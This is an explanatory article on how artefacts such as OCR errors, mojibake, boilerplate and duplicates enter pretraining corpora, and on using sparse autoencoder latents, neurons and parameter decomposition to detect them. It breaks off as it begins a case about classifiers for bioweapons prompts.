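# Detecting and removing pretraining data artefacts with interpretability features in language models

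## How pretraining corpora come to contain artefacts

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text called the corpus. Much of the corpus comes from web pages and scanned documents, and the software that turns these into plain text leaves traces such as garbled characters, menu items in the middle of an article, page numbers inside a sentence, and the same notice repeated many thousands of times. An artefact is a pattern in the data that comes from collecting or processing the text rather than from its author's meaning.

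Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders to study what happens inside a trained model. A sparse autoencoder splits the model's internal activity into features, which are properties of text that the model represents. Some features respond mainly to artefacts, so they could help developers find and remove artefacts from a corpus. Developers were cleaning corpora long before sparse autoencoders existed, so their usefulness for this task depends on what the older methods miss.

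### The case of "vegetative electron microscopy"

One artefact with an unusually full history is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that had reached nearly two dozen scientific papers by early 2025. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that a Russian chemist flagged the phrase in a journal article in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum for comments on published research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, guessed that it came from a two-column article from 1959, in which "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across both columns produces the phrase.

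In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the phrase to the column error in two scanned papers from the 1950s and to a possible mistranslation from Farsi. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 use the phrase in their English captions and abstracts. Both origins are inferred, but the dates of the Iranian papers suggest a mistranslation because GPT-3 did not yet exist.

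The three researchers then gave snippets of the original papers to several language models. GPT-3 consistently completed them with the nonsense phrase. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not, but the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did. Based on what developers have disclosed about their training data, Snoswell and colleagues think the phrase most likely entered the models through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but OpenAI does not publish enough detail to confirm this. A reader had noticed the odd phrase, and the researchers tested the models by prompting them, without using interpretability methods.

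### From page to tokens

Web crawlers collect the same text repeatedly because they identify pages by address rather than by the work they contain. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the data behind an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Removing exact copies reduced the initial 245 billion raw web pages to 97 billion. Library collections also contain duplicates. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and found scans that Google had uploaded three times and newspaper issues catalogued under several identifiers.

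An extractor then converts each page's HTML to text. Menus, advertisements, sidebars and footers surround the main content, and according to *AICC* (2025), developers have given comparatively little attention to removing them. Many extractors rely on rules of thumb. For example, jusText splits a page into blocks and classifies each as content or boilerplate by its length, link density and share of very common words (*Beyond a Single Extractor*, 2026). Such rules can keep a long cookie notice written in full sentences and discard a short caption.

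The choice of processing tool affects the whole corpus. Freeburg (2026) reports in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that C4, a widely used web corpus, kept only lines ending in sentence-final punctuation, which removed the headings. Books3, a large collection of books, was full of Markdown symbols because the conversion script ran at its default settings. Freeburg found structural markup, such as heading signs and bullets, in 4.0% of C4's documents and in 74.0% of documents in a part of the Dolma 3 corpus that a vision model had transcribed from PDFs. A second measurement of the Dolma 3 documents gave 69.3%.

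Character decoding errors leave very visible artefacts. Computers store text as bytes, and a program that assumes the wrong encoding turns "é" into "Ã©". Such text is called mojibake. *GlotCC* (2024), which presents a web corpus for minority languages, lists mojibake among six kinds of noise. The others include runs of the replacement character (U+FFFD, which software prints where it cannot decode a byte), words with a space after every letter, and gibberish in Latin letters from misread Arabic PDFs.

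Optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts text from scanned documents, confuses letters, preserves the hyphens at line ends and sometimes merges columns. For *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) processed Harvard Library's scanned books, about a million volumes. They often found page numbers and running heads mixed into the prose, and tables and sheet music came out as fragments.

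Newer OCR systems use vision-language models, which generate a transcription partly from the image and partly from what text usually looks like. Their mistakes are harder to see. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) compared such a model with a conventional OCR design and found that the model's output stays linguistically plausible and may silently normalise the source. Reflection AI also found that the OCR model sometimes repeated the same passage in a loop when a page was blank or unclear.

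Deduplication comes next, and near copies need a statistical test. Kocur used the common one, MinHash. It cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity *J* of two documents is the number of distinct runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. MinHash summarises each document in 64 numbers, built so that two documents agree on any given number with probability *J*. The program sorts the numbers into eight bands of eight and compares only those pairs that agree throughout at least one band, so a pair comes up for comparison with probability

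1 − (1 − *J*⁸)⁸.

That is 0.99 for a similarity of 0.9 but only 0.77 for a similarity of 0.8, the threshold at which Kocur counted two documents as duplicates. Some newspaper issues that the library had filed twice survived deduplication because their copies had a similarity of about 0.75. OCR had garbled each copy differently, or the copies differed in some other way. Comparing whole documents also misses a paragraph repeated across thousands of otherwise different pages.

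Filters discard text that looks bad, which leaves gaps in the corpus. One of Kocur's rules drops a line if fewer than 55% of its words are alphabetic. The dropped lines held 52% of all the digits, so tables and price lists are underrepresented in the finished corpus. At Reflection AI, near-duplicate removal cut the English web text from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion. Rule-based filters then reduced it to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers to 9.7 trillion.

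Finally, a tokeniser converts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers derive the vocabulary from frequent strings, so junk that appears often can get its own token. Broken words take more tokens than whole ones. Cargnelutti and colleagues therefore used the number of tokens per word as a warning sign, and found that the English volumes furthest from a typical 1.25 consisted mainly of tables, graphs and sheet music.

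For training, a program joins the documents end to end and cuts the stream into sequences of equal length, 16,384 tokens in Reflection AI's case. The cuts can fall partway through a document, so a sequence may start or end mid-text. If the cuts stay fixed, every pass over the data repeats the same sequences, and a very long document can fill several neighbouring batches and make the training error dip at intervals. Reflection AI therefore moves the cuts at random on each pass and scatters the sequences.

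### What counts as an artefact

Whether a pattern is an artefact depends on where it comes from, so the same characters can be an artefact in one document and content in another. Base64, for example, is a scheme for writing binary data, such as an image, as letters, digits and a few symbols. If an extractor leaves the base64 code of an embedded picture in the text of a news article, the string is an artefact, because the author put a picture there. In a lesson on base64, the same string is part of the content. Similarly, a stray closing HTML tag after a recipe is left over from extraction, while the tags in a web design tutorial are part of its subject. A filtering rule therefore needs to use the surrounding text as well as the characters themselves to distinguish these cases.

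A licence notice at the foot of a million pages is a harder case, because somebody wrote it deliberately and it is ordinary text on any single page. But the author did not intend it to occur so often. A site template and a crawler produced the million copies, so a model is trained on the notice far more often than any human reader would see it. The definition still covers this case if "pattern" includes how often a text occurs as well as what it looks like.

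Artefacts can also become authored text. "Vegetative electron microscopy" began as an artefact in scans of 1950s papers, but became an author's mistake when a researcher typed it into a manuscript. News reports now quote the phrase legitimately, and Snoswell and colleagues point out that a keyword filter for it would delete their own article.

Whether a pattern is a defect depends on what the model is for. Old Polish spellings such as "blizko" look like misreadings to modern readers, but Kocur kept them because the corpus was meant to capture period language. Freeburg notes that the developers of Llama 3 removed Markdown from web text because they found it harmed performance, but preserved the structure of pages with mathematics and code. Reflection AI tested a standard set of web filters on the technical web pages it had selected for its own model. The filters would have removed 80–88% of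 the tokens in each technical field, about 1.8 trillion in all. Some defects are not artefacts. For example, a programmer may save a file of hexadecimal data on purpose, but Reflection AI discards such files because a model can learn little from them.

### Why models represent artefacts

No developer sets out to teach a model about menus or scanning errors. The training objective is enough. Pretraining adjusts the model to minimise the average, over all tokens in the corpus, of

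−log *p*(next token | preceding tokens),

so anything in the preceding text that sharpens the prediction is worth representing, whatever its origin.

Suppose that one in ten occurrences of the word "Home" is in a navigation menu, where a vertical bar follows it 90% of the time, and that in prose a bar follows it once in a thousand times. A model that cannot distinguish menus from prose minimises its average error by giving the bar a probability of about 9%, so its prediction error is 3.5 bits each time a bar appears. A model that recognises the menu gives the bar 90%, and its error is 0.15 bits. Menus are so regular that recognising them reduces error at nearly every token. Recognising OCR noise also helps, even though nobody can predict which letter will be misread next. A page with ten misread words probably has more, so a model that detects the noise can spread its probability over more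 possible tokens.

Freeburg made the closest measurement, using five pretrained models of 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters. Deleting a heading-like line made the prose after it harder to predict, but writing the same line in a different notation made no difference. The models were evidently using a regular formatting cue. However, part of the effect may come from losing the words in the heading, and a change in prediction error does not show how a model represents the cue internally.

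### Conventional detectors and their error rates

Most cleaning relies on simple rules. Kocur flagged a word as suspicious if it had a noise symbol inside it, a digit attached to a letter, a capital after a lower-case letter, or four or more letters and no vowel. These rules flagged 1.83% of the 3.11 billion words in the scanned part of the Polish corpus. They flagged 0.26% of words in a smaller collection that people had transcribed by hand, a rough indication of how often they misfire on clean text. Kocur took the difference, 1.57%, as an estimate of the true corruption remaining after a line filter. The correction is rough, since the rules flagged 77% of the words in one document from the clean collection, more than in any scanned document.

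Reading by hand revealed much more damage. Kocur drew twenty passages of about 400 characters and tried to correct them. Eleven were legible, with a character error rate of 0.68%. The other nine were beyond repair because either two columns ran together line by line, or a clause broke off and a fragment of a neighbouring article followed. Every line in them had passed the filters. Twenty passages from twelve documents are too few to establish the true share of unrecoverable text, and Kocur worked without the page images. This kind of scrambling probably also produced "vegetative electron microscopy", and rules about characters cannot detect it because each word is intact.

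Repetition is easier to catch. Reflection AI's detector for OCR loops measures how much a page compresses and how much of it consists of repeated strings, lines, table rows and short word sequences. It also accounts for the type of page region, since tables can legitimately contain repetition. Of the pages it flagged, 89.5% contained a loop. It caught 92.0% of all loops and 99.3% of severe ones, and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages.

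Other detectors learn from labelled examples. Cargnelutti and colleagues had a language model label about 235,000 lines of OCR text by type, then trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier marked 13.02% of the 18.4 billion lines in the Harvard books as noise or broken text. This figure is a coarse signal rather than an error rate, because the classifier agreed with its reference labels only 71% of the time and found just 7 million page numbers in 335 million pages, which is far too few. For whole volumes, two separate OCR quality scores each averaged about 88 out of 100, but they differed by about ten points for books from the eighteenth and twentieth centuries, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

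Quality classifiers learn from documents that people or models have judged good or bad, then give each new document a single score. Style can affect that score. Common Crawl cites a test in which reformatting documents to resemble Wikipedia reversed the decision of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used classifier, on about 7% of them.

Nearly all these tools depend on someone having already thought of the defect. *GlotCC* trained its system on the six kinds of noise its developers had encountered. Reflection AI wrote its loop detector after seeing loops. An automated screening tool for scientific papers now flags "vegetative electron microscopy", but, as Snoswell and colleagues observe, only because people already know about the phrase. A quality classifier does not need a list of defects, but it still needs judged examples, and a low score does not identify the fault. Sparse autoencoders learn from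 a model's activations without labels, so their features could, in principle, reveal an artefact that nobody has yet described.

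## How sparse autoencoder features are extracted and read

### Activations and neurons

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks that add to the vector. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector a model computes for a given token at a given layer, either in the residual stream or inside a block. If a model has detected that a token belongs to a page menu, later layers can use that information only if some activation encodes it.

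The hidden units of an MLP are its neurons, and each one computes a single number per token. A neuron that is active on an artefact may also be active on unrelated kinds of text, and interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined the 512 neurons of a one-layer model trained on the Pile, a pretraining corpus that mixes web pages, books, code and scientific papers. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A filter that used this neuron to remove stray HTTP requests would also delete dialogue and Korean text.

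The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread over many neurons. This is possible because a space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. The directions interfere slightly, which does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once. Most features are rare enough for that. For example, hardly any token is both Korean and part of an HTTP request.

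Bricken and colleagues also found that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, because polysemanticity can lower the training loss. They imagined a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds to only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two contexts, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. They therefore stopped trying to build models whose neurons each respond to one feature, and looked for a way to separate the features of an ordinary trained model.

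### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rebuilds each activation from a few units, called latents, out of a large dictionary. The encoder computes how active each latent is:

**z** = ReLU(*W*_enc(**x** − **b**_pre) + **b**_enc).

Here **x** is the activation, *W*_enc is a matrix with one row per latent, and the two **b** terms are constant offsets that the SAE learns. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its value in **z**:

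**x̂** = *W*_dec **z** + **b**_pre.

Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁,

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a constant λ. The penalty makes the SAE use few latents. Each direction has a fixed length of one, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the values smaller.

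This objective does not measure whether latents are meaningful, so the method assumes that the most efficient way to rebuild activations from a few parts is to use the parts the model combined to produce them. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on eight billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely.

### A worked example and three variants

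Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 1), and the dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. The dot products of the activation with each direction are 3, 1 and −3. ReLU turns these into 3, 1 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds (3, 1) exactly. The dictionary needs both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) because a latent's value cannot be negative, so opposite directions can stand for unrelated features.

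The L1 penalty distorts this result. With λ = 1, the exact reconstruction has an error of 0 and a penalty of 4. If the encoder offset lowers the two active values to 2.5 and 0.5, the error rises to 0.5 but the penalty falls to 3, so the total drops from 4 to 3.5. Training therefore favours values that are too small. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes this shrinkage as one reason to drop the L1 penalty.

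TopK keeps the *k* largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. The developer fixes the number of active latents in advance, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. A latent keeps its full value if it exceeds θ and becomes zero otherwise. JumpReLU's penalty counts active latents regardless of their size, so it does not shrink them.

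| Variant | Latent values | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no penalty | 3, 1, 0 | (3, 1) | 0 |
| ReLU, L1 penalty with λ = 1 | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | (2.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 2 | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 1 |
| TopK, *k* = 1 | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 1 |

JumpReLU and TopK agree here but not in general. For the activation (1.5, 1), a threshold of 2 leaves no latent active, while TopK with *k* = 1 keeps the 1.5. For (3, 2.5), the threshold keeps both latents, while TopK discards the second even though it is strong. This difference matters for detecting artefacts because, if the second latent represented garbled text, a zero could mean that the text was clean, that the signal fell below JumpReLU's threshold, or that TopK kept a stronger latent instead.

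Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity, and that this advantage grew with dictionary size. They trained their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Large dictionaries tend to have many dead latents, which stop activating during training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died, but initialising the encoder differently and adding a loss term reduced this to 7% in the largest SAE.

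Even this SAE loses much of the information in the model's activations. The standard test replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model predicts text. On one common scale, where 0% means setting the activations to zero and 100% means leaving them unchanged, the 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2%. This score overstates the SAE's quality, because zeroing the residual stream harms predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores high. By the researchers' preferred measure, GPT-4 with the reconstructions in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. So a model may well represent an artefact for which its SAE has no latent.

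A lower reconstruction error does not guarantee better latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single latent each, by having a direction for every activation, but it would explain nothing. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number they could use to judge whether an SAE was working and did not find one, so they inspected latents by hand alongside the numerical checks.

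### How researchers read a latent

Training an SAE produces numbered directions, one for each latent, with no descriptions. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers run a large sample of text through the model and the SAE, record where the latent is active and how strongly, and read the surrounding text. They usually start with the examples where the latent is most active, which tend to be the clearest, but these can be a small and unrepresentative share of all the text that activates it.

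Bricken and colleagues used a latent for Arabic script to show how much a latent's weaker examples can differ from its strongest. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the model's pretraining data, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The share was 25% among the weakest activations and 98% among activations above 5. Anyone who looked only at the top examples would have thought the latent almost perfectly precise. If this were an artefact feature, a developer who deleted only text with activations above 5 would lose little clean text, but would miss all the artefacts that activated the latent weakly.

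The latent also missed some Arabic. In a sample of text, it did not activate on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a different latent activated on exactly those five. When the tokeniser split an Arabic character into two tokens, the original latent usually activated only on the second token, and a third latent activated on the first. One property of the text can therefore be spread over several latents. Larger dictionaries often divide a property more finely, which researchers call feature splitting, so someone searching for an artefact may need to gather a group of latents.

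Activation density, the share of tokens on which a latent is active, gives a first idea of how common its subject is. Bricken and colleagues found it extremely useful as a guide while training SAEs. A latent that is active on a third of all tokens is unlikely to mark mojibake, and one that is never active cannot mark anything. But density measures how often the latent responds, which differs from how often the artefact occurs. The two are related by

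share of artefact tokens = density × precision ÷ sensitivity.

If a latent fired on 0.01% of tokens and detected an artefact with 50% precision and 25% recall, the artefact would cover 0.02% of tokens, twice the latent's density.

Density also depends on the text in the sample. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a web corpus for pretraining, through an SAE with about 131,000 latents per layer. On average, 15% of the latents in a layer were never active, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With text from the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active. A latent for a rare artefact can look dead because the sample does not contain the artefact.

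Researchers can also check how a latent affects the model's predictions. In its final step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, which it converts into a probability. Multiplying a latent's direction by the model's output weights shows which tokens' scores the latent directly raises or lowers. The Arabic-script latent raised the scores of Arabic characters and pieces of those characters the most. The SAE was not trained on the model's predictions, so this match was independent evidence that the latent captured something the model uses.

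These output weights can be misleading. Bricken and colleagues warn that a latent's effect on the output may be too small to matter, that other features may already have made the tokens very unlikely, and that the calculation only approximates how a model rescales its activations. They checked by ablation. When they set the Arabic-script latent to zero and ran the rest of the model, it predicted Arabic tokens less well, as expected. Their model had only one layer, so the latent affected the output almost directly. In a deeper model, later layers can transform or cancel a latent's effect.

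### Automatic labels

Nobody can read millions of latents by hand, so researchers have language models describe them. The pipeline that Paulo and colleagues built shows a labelling model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 passages of 32 tokens each that activate a latent. It highlights the active tokens and lists how strongly the latent activated on each. The model then writes a short description of what the passages have in common. This cost about $200 per million latents.

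The choice of passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest examples, the labels were concise and specific but often failed to cover the rest of the latent's activity. When they drew examples evenly from ten bands of activation strength, the labels covered more but could become too vague to be useful. They also expected the pipeline to describe features poorly if those features depend on longer stretches of text. Some artefacts are of this kind, because 32 tokens are too few to show that an OCR system has repeated a whole paragraph or that the same notice appears at the bottom of a million pages.

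A second model can score the label. In detection scoring, the model is given the label and a passage and predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the latent is active on those tokens. Comparing the two scores can expose a label that names the right token but omits the context the latent depends on. Suppose a latent responds to the word "Home" only in menus, but its label mentions only the word. The label would score well in fuzzing because the marked word matches it, but worse in detection because "Home" also occurs in passages where the latent is inactive.

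Some latents have no simple description in terms of the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words related to reputation. They therefore added a score for how well a label explains the text a model generates when researchers increase or suppress the latent. A label with a good score of any type can still be wrong, and later tests of labels found serious failures.

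### A latent for encoding errors

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, lists one that relates to a real artefact. GPT-4o-mini labelled it "special characters or symbols often associated with text encoding errors". It is latent 28512 in a ReLU SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of the first MLP (layer 0) in Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters. This version of the model learned from a deduplicated copy of the Pile.

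Neuronpedia lists the latent's density as 0.006%, measured on 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens each from a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. The latent was therefore active on about 250 of the 4,194,304 tokens, or between about 231 and 272 given that the published density is rounded. A density this low is equally consistent with a rare artefact and with an uncommon symbol that authors use on purpose.

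The token that the latent suppresses most is "¿½", with a weight of −3.40. This is mojibake from the replacement character �. UTF-8, the encoding that nearly all web pages use, stores � as the three bytes EF, BF and BD in hexadecimal. If a program wrongly reads those bytes as Windows-1252, an older encoding with one byte per character, it displays "ï¿½", whose last two characters are the fragment on the dashboard.

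But the dashboard would show "¿½" even if no program had misread the �. Pythia's tokeniser works on bytes and gives each of the 256 possible bytes a printable stand-in, so that any text can be written with a small alphabet. As a result, intact text can look broken. In *Turning a byte pair encoded string back to its surface form*, the Japanese for "Please contact us" becomes a string beginning "ãģĬåķı". People training tokenisers on Persian and Amharic reported the same thing in the GitHub thread *ByteLevelBPETokenizer output seems weird* and learned that it was expected. In this notation, "¿½" means the bytes BF and BD. These are the last two bytes of an ordinary �, but also of the common Chinese characters 忽 and 追, which differ from � only in their first byte.

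The other suppressed tokens include "Ĺ", "ī", "ħ", "¬" and "¼", which stand for the bytes 97, 89, 85, AC and BC. All ten tokens on the list consist of bytes between 80 and BF. In UTF-8 these are continuation bytes, which can complete a character but never begin one. The latent therefore lowers the scores of tokens that would continue a partly written character. It mostly promotes word endings, such as "culus", "aceae" and "furt", along with a complete non-breaking hyphen.

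Several kinds of latent would produce this list. A latent that is active at the end of a � should suppress continuation bytes, because the character is finished. So should a latent that is active at the end of any accented letter or copyright sign, and that latent would be useless for finding errors. The promoted word endings could follow either a damaged character or an intact "é" in the middle of a word. Output weights relate to what may come next, whereas the label describes the text that activates the latent. The weights are also weak evidence about the model's behaviour, since this latent is in the first layer and later layers can change its effect.

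Neuronpedia gives no score for how well the label predicts the latent's activity. The label is also vague, because "special characters" covers a lot of legitimate text. If GPT-4o-mini saw the tokens in the stand-in notation, it might have mistaken intact Persian for garbled text. The most direct check would be to read the 250 or so tokens in context and count how many belong to damaged text. Until someone does that, the latent is only a candidate artefact feature.

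### Single neurons

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed impossible to read, a view that several research groups challenged in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons explained a model's behaviour with as few active units as SAEs did. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons.

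Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures are extensions of a single theme. During training, one neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

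Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Better tools probably explain much of the change, but the standard may also have loosened. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

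In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in another Qwen model, which has 35 billion parameters. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. Using only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is easier than telling encoding errors from legitimate accented letters. The researchers also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

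The sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so a person explaining a prediction by the largest model would have far more neurons to read.

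In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report a narrower finding than Cammarata's. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that adds a single concept can still respond to unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, adds the name "John" both in texts about the password cracker John the Ripper and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel.

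For data cleaning, the text that activates a neuron matters more than the tokens it promotes. A neuron that always promotes a vertical bar might respond to page menus, but also to Markdown tables and code, and a filter built on it would remove all three. In the closest practical test, which concerned harmful text, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons as detectors without training anything (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). These neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons would still be an easy first choice, since every model already has them, whereas training an SAE takes billions of activations.

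### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition splits up a model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, whereas SAEs and neurons describe its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile.

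VPD writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple pieces, plus a small remainder:

*W* ≈ Σ **u**_c **v**_cᵀ.

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads one direction **v** from the incoming activation and writes one direction **u** to the output. For the earlier activation (3, 1), a subcomponent with **v** = (1, 0) and **u** = (0, 2) reads the value 3 and writes (0, 6). A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

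VPD trains a second network to give each subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 for every token. An importance of 0 means researchers should be able to remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. Training lowers the importances while searching for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal changes the output most. This search, which is the adversarial part of the name, penalises a decomposition that works only when researchers remove all the unimportant subcomponents together.

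Causal importance values could serve the same purpose as SAE latent activations. A subcomponent that is causally important only on broken characters would be a candidate marker for them. Its importance would also be evidence that the model uses it, whereas an SAE latent requires an ablation to show this. However, the model may represent an artefact at a token where it doesn't affect the prediction. Causal importance there should be close to zero, so a tool that relied on it to find every damaged passage would miss those cases.

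Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a block's output from its input. VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features and showed less feature splitting, which would make it easier to find all the parts that respond to one artefact. Because the subcomponents are pieces of the model's own weights, researchers can also edit them directly, as Bushnaq and colleagues did with emoticon predictions. But they decomposed a tiny model, whereas Gao and colleagues had already trained an SAE on GPT-4 in 2024.

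## Finding artefacts in labelled datasets

Reading latents one at a time is a slow way to look for artefacts. The search is much quicker if the text is already sorted into two groups, such as harmful and harmless prompts, because a researcher can first read the latents that are more active in one group than in the other.

The results in this section come from labelled datasets used to train or test classifiers, or from post-training data. These datasets contain prompts, headlines, single sentences and short articles. None is a pretraining corpus, which has no such labels and is far larger.

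### Ranking latents by mean difference

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used the simplest form of the search. They ran each text through a model and its SAE and recorded the value of every latent at the last token. The score of latent *i* is the absolute difference between its averages in the two groups:

*D*_i = | (1/*n*₁) Σ_{j in group 1} *z*_ji − (1/*n*₀) Σ_{j in group 0} *z*_ji |.

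Here *z*_ji is the value of latent *i* on text *j*, and the groups contain *n*₁ and *n*₀ texts. The researcher sorts the latents by *D* and reads text that activates the top few. If the label is "harmful", a top latent that responds to descriptions of weapons fits the label, but one that responds to question marks probably means the groups differ in some way unrelated to harm.

A pattern like that is a spurious correlation: it predicts the label in this dataset but has no connection with the property the label names. It is often an artefact of how the dataset's creators collected or processed the two groups. But people who make harmful requests might actually ask fewer questions, in which case the pattern comes from how they write. The ranking cannot distinguish these cases, so the researcher also has to find out how the creators built the dataset.

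The raw difference favours latents that take large values. Suppose one latent averages 6 in the first group and 4 in the second, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. Another averages 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first latent has the larger difference, 2 against 1, but the second separates the groups far better. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks latents by Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference by the standard deviation and gives 0.2 for the first latent and 2 for the second.

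Researchers often report how well a latent separates two groups of texts as an AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the latent has a higher value on a random text from one group than on a random text from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A latent can also rank highly by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that many apparent correlations arise this way when researchers examine thousands of latents. If none of 131,072 latents had any connection with the label, about 1,300 would still pass a significance test at the 1% level. Repeating the test on held-out texts removes most of these, but not the spurious correlations caused by the dataset's artefacts, because the held-out texts come from the same dataset and contain the same artefacts.

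SAEs may capture superficial patterns more easily than complex ones, which would help a search for artefacts. In each of 22 setups, Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's *d* between text with step-by-step reasoning and text without it. Inserting a few associated tokens into text without reasoning activated 45–90% of these latents, depending on the setup.

Their explanation is based on the L1 penalty. Suppose reasoning text always adds 1 to the activation along one direction, which represents a cue such as the word "wait". It also adds a varied component of length about 1, spread over 100 other directions. With λ = 0.4, the penalty lowers every latent's value by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps a value of 0.8, but the other directions have a typical size of 0.1, so about 95% of them are set to zero. A full stop or a stray bracket is the same kind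 of cue. The calculation assumes the SAE has already learned the right directions, so it illustrates a tendency and does not prove that trained SAEs behave this way.

### Formatting instructions in bioweapons prompts

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic described an early case in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they presented as preliminary work. They were training classifiers on mostly synthetic data to recognise prompts that sought harmful information about biological weapons. Their classifier used logistic regression, which multiplies each latent's value by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. They looked for artefacts by reading the latents with the largest coefficients, rather than those with the largest mean differences.

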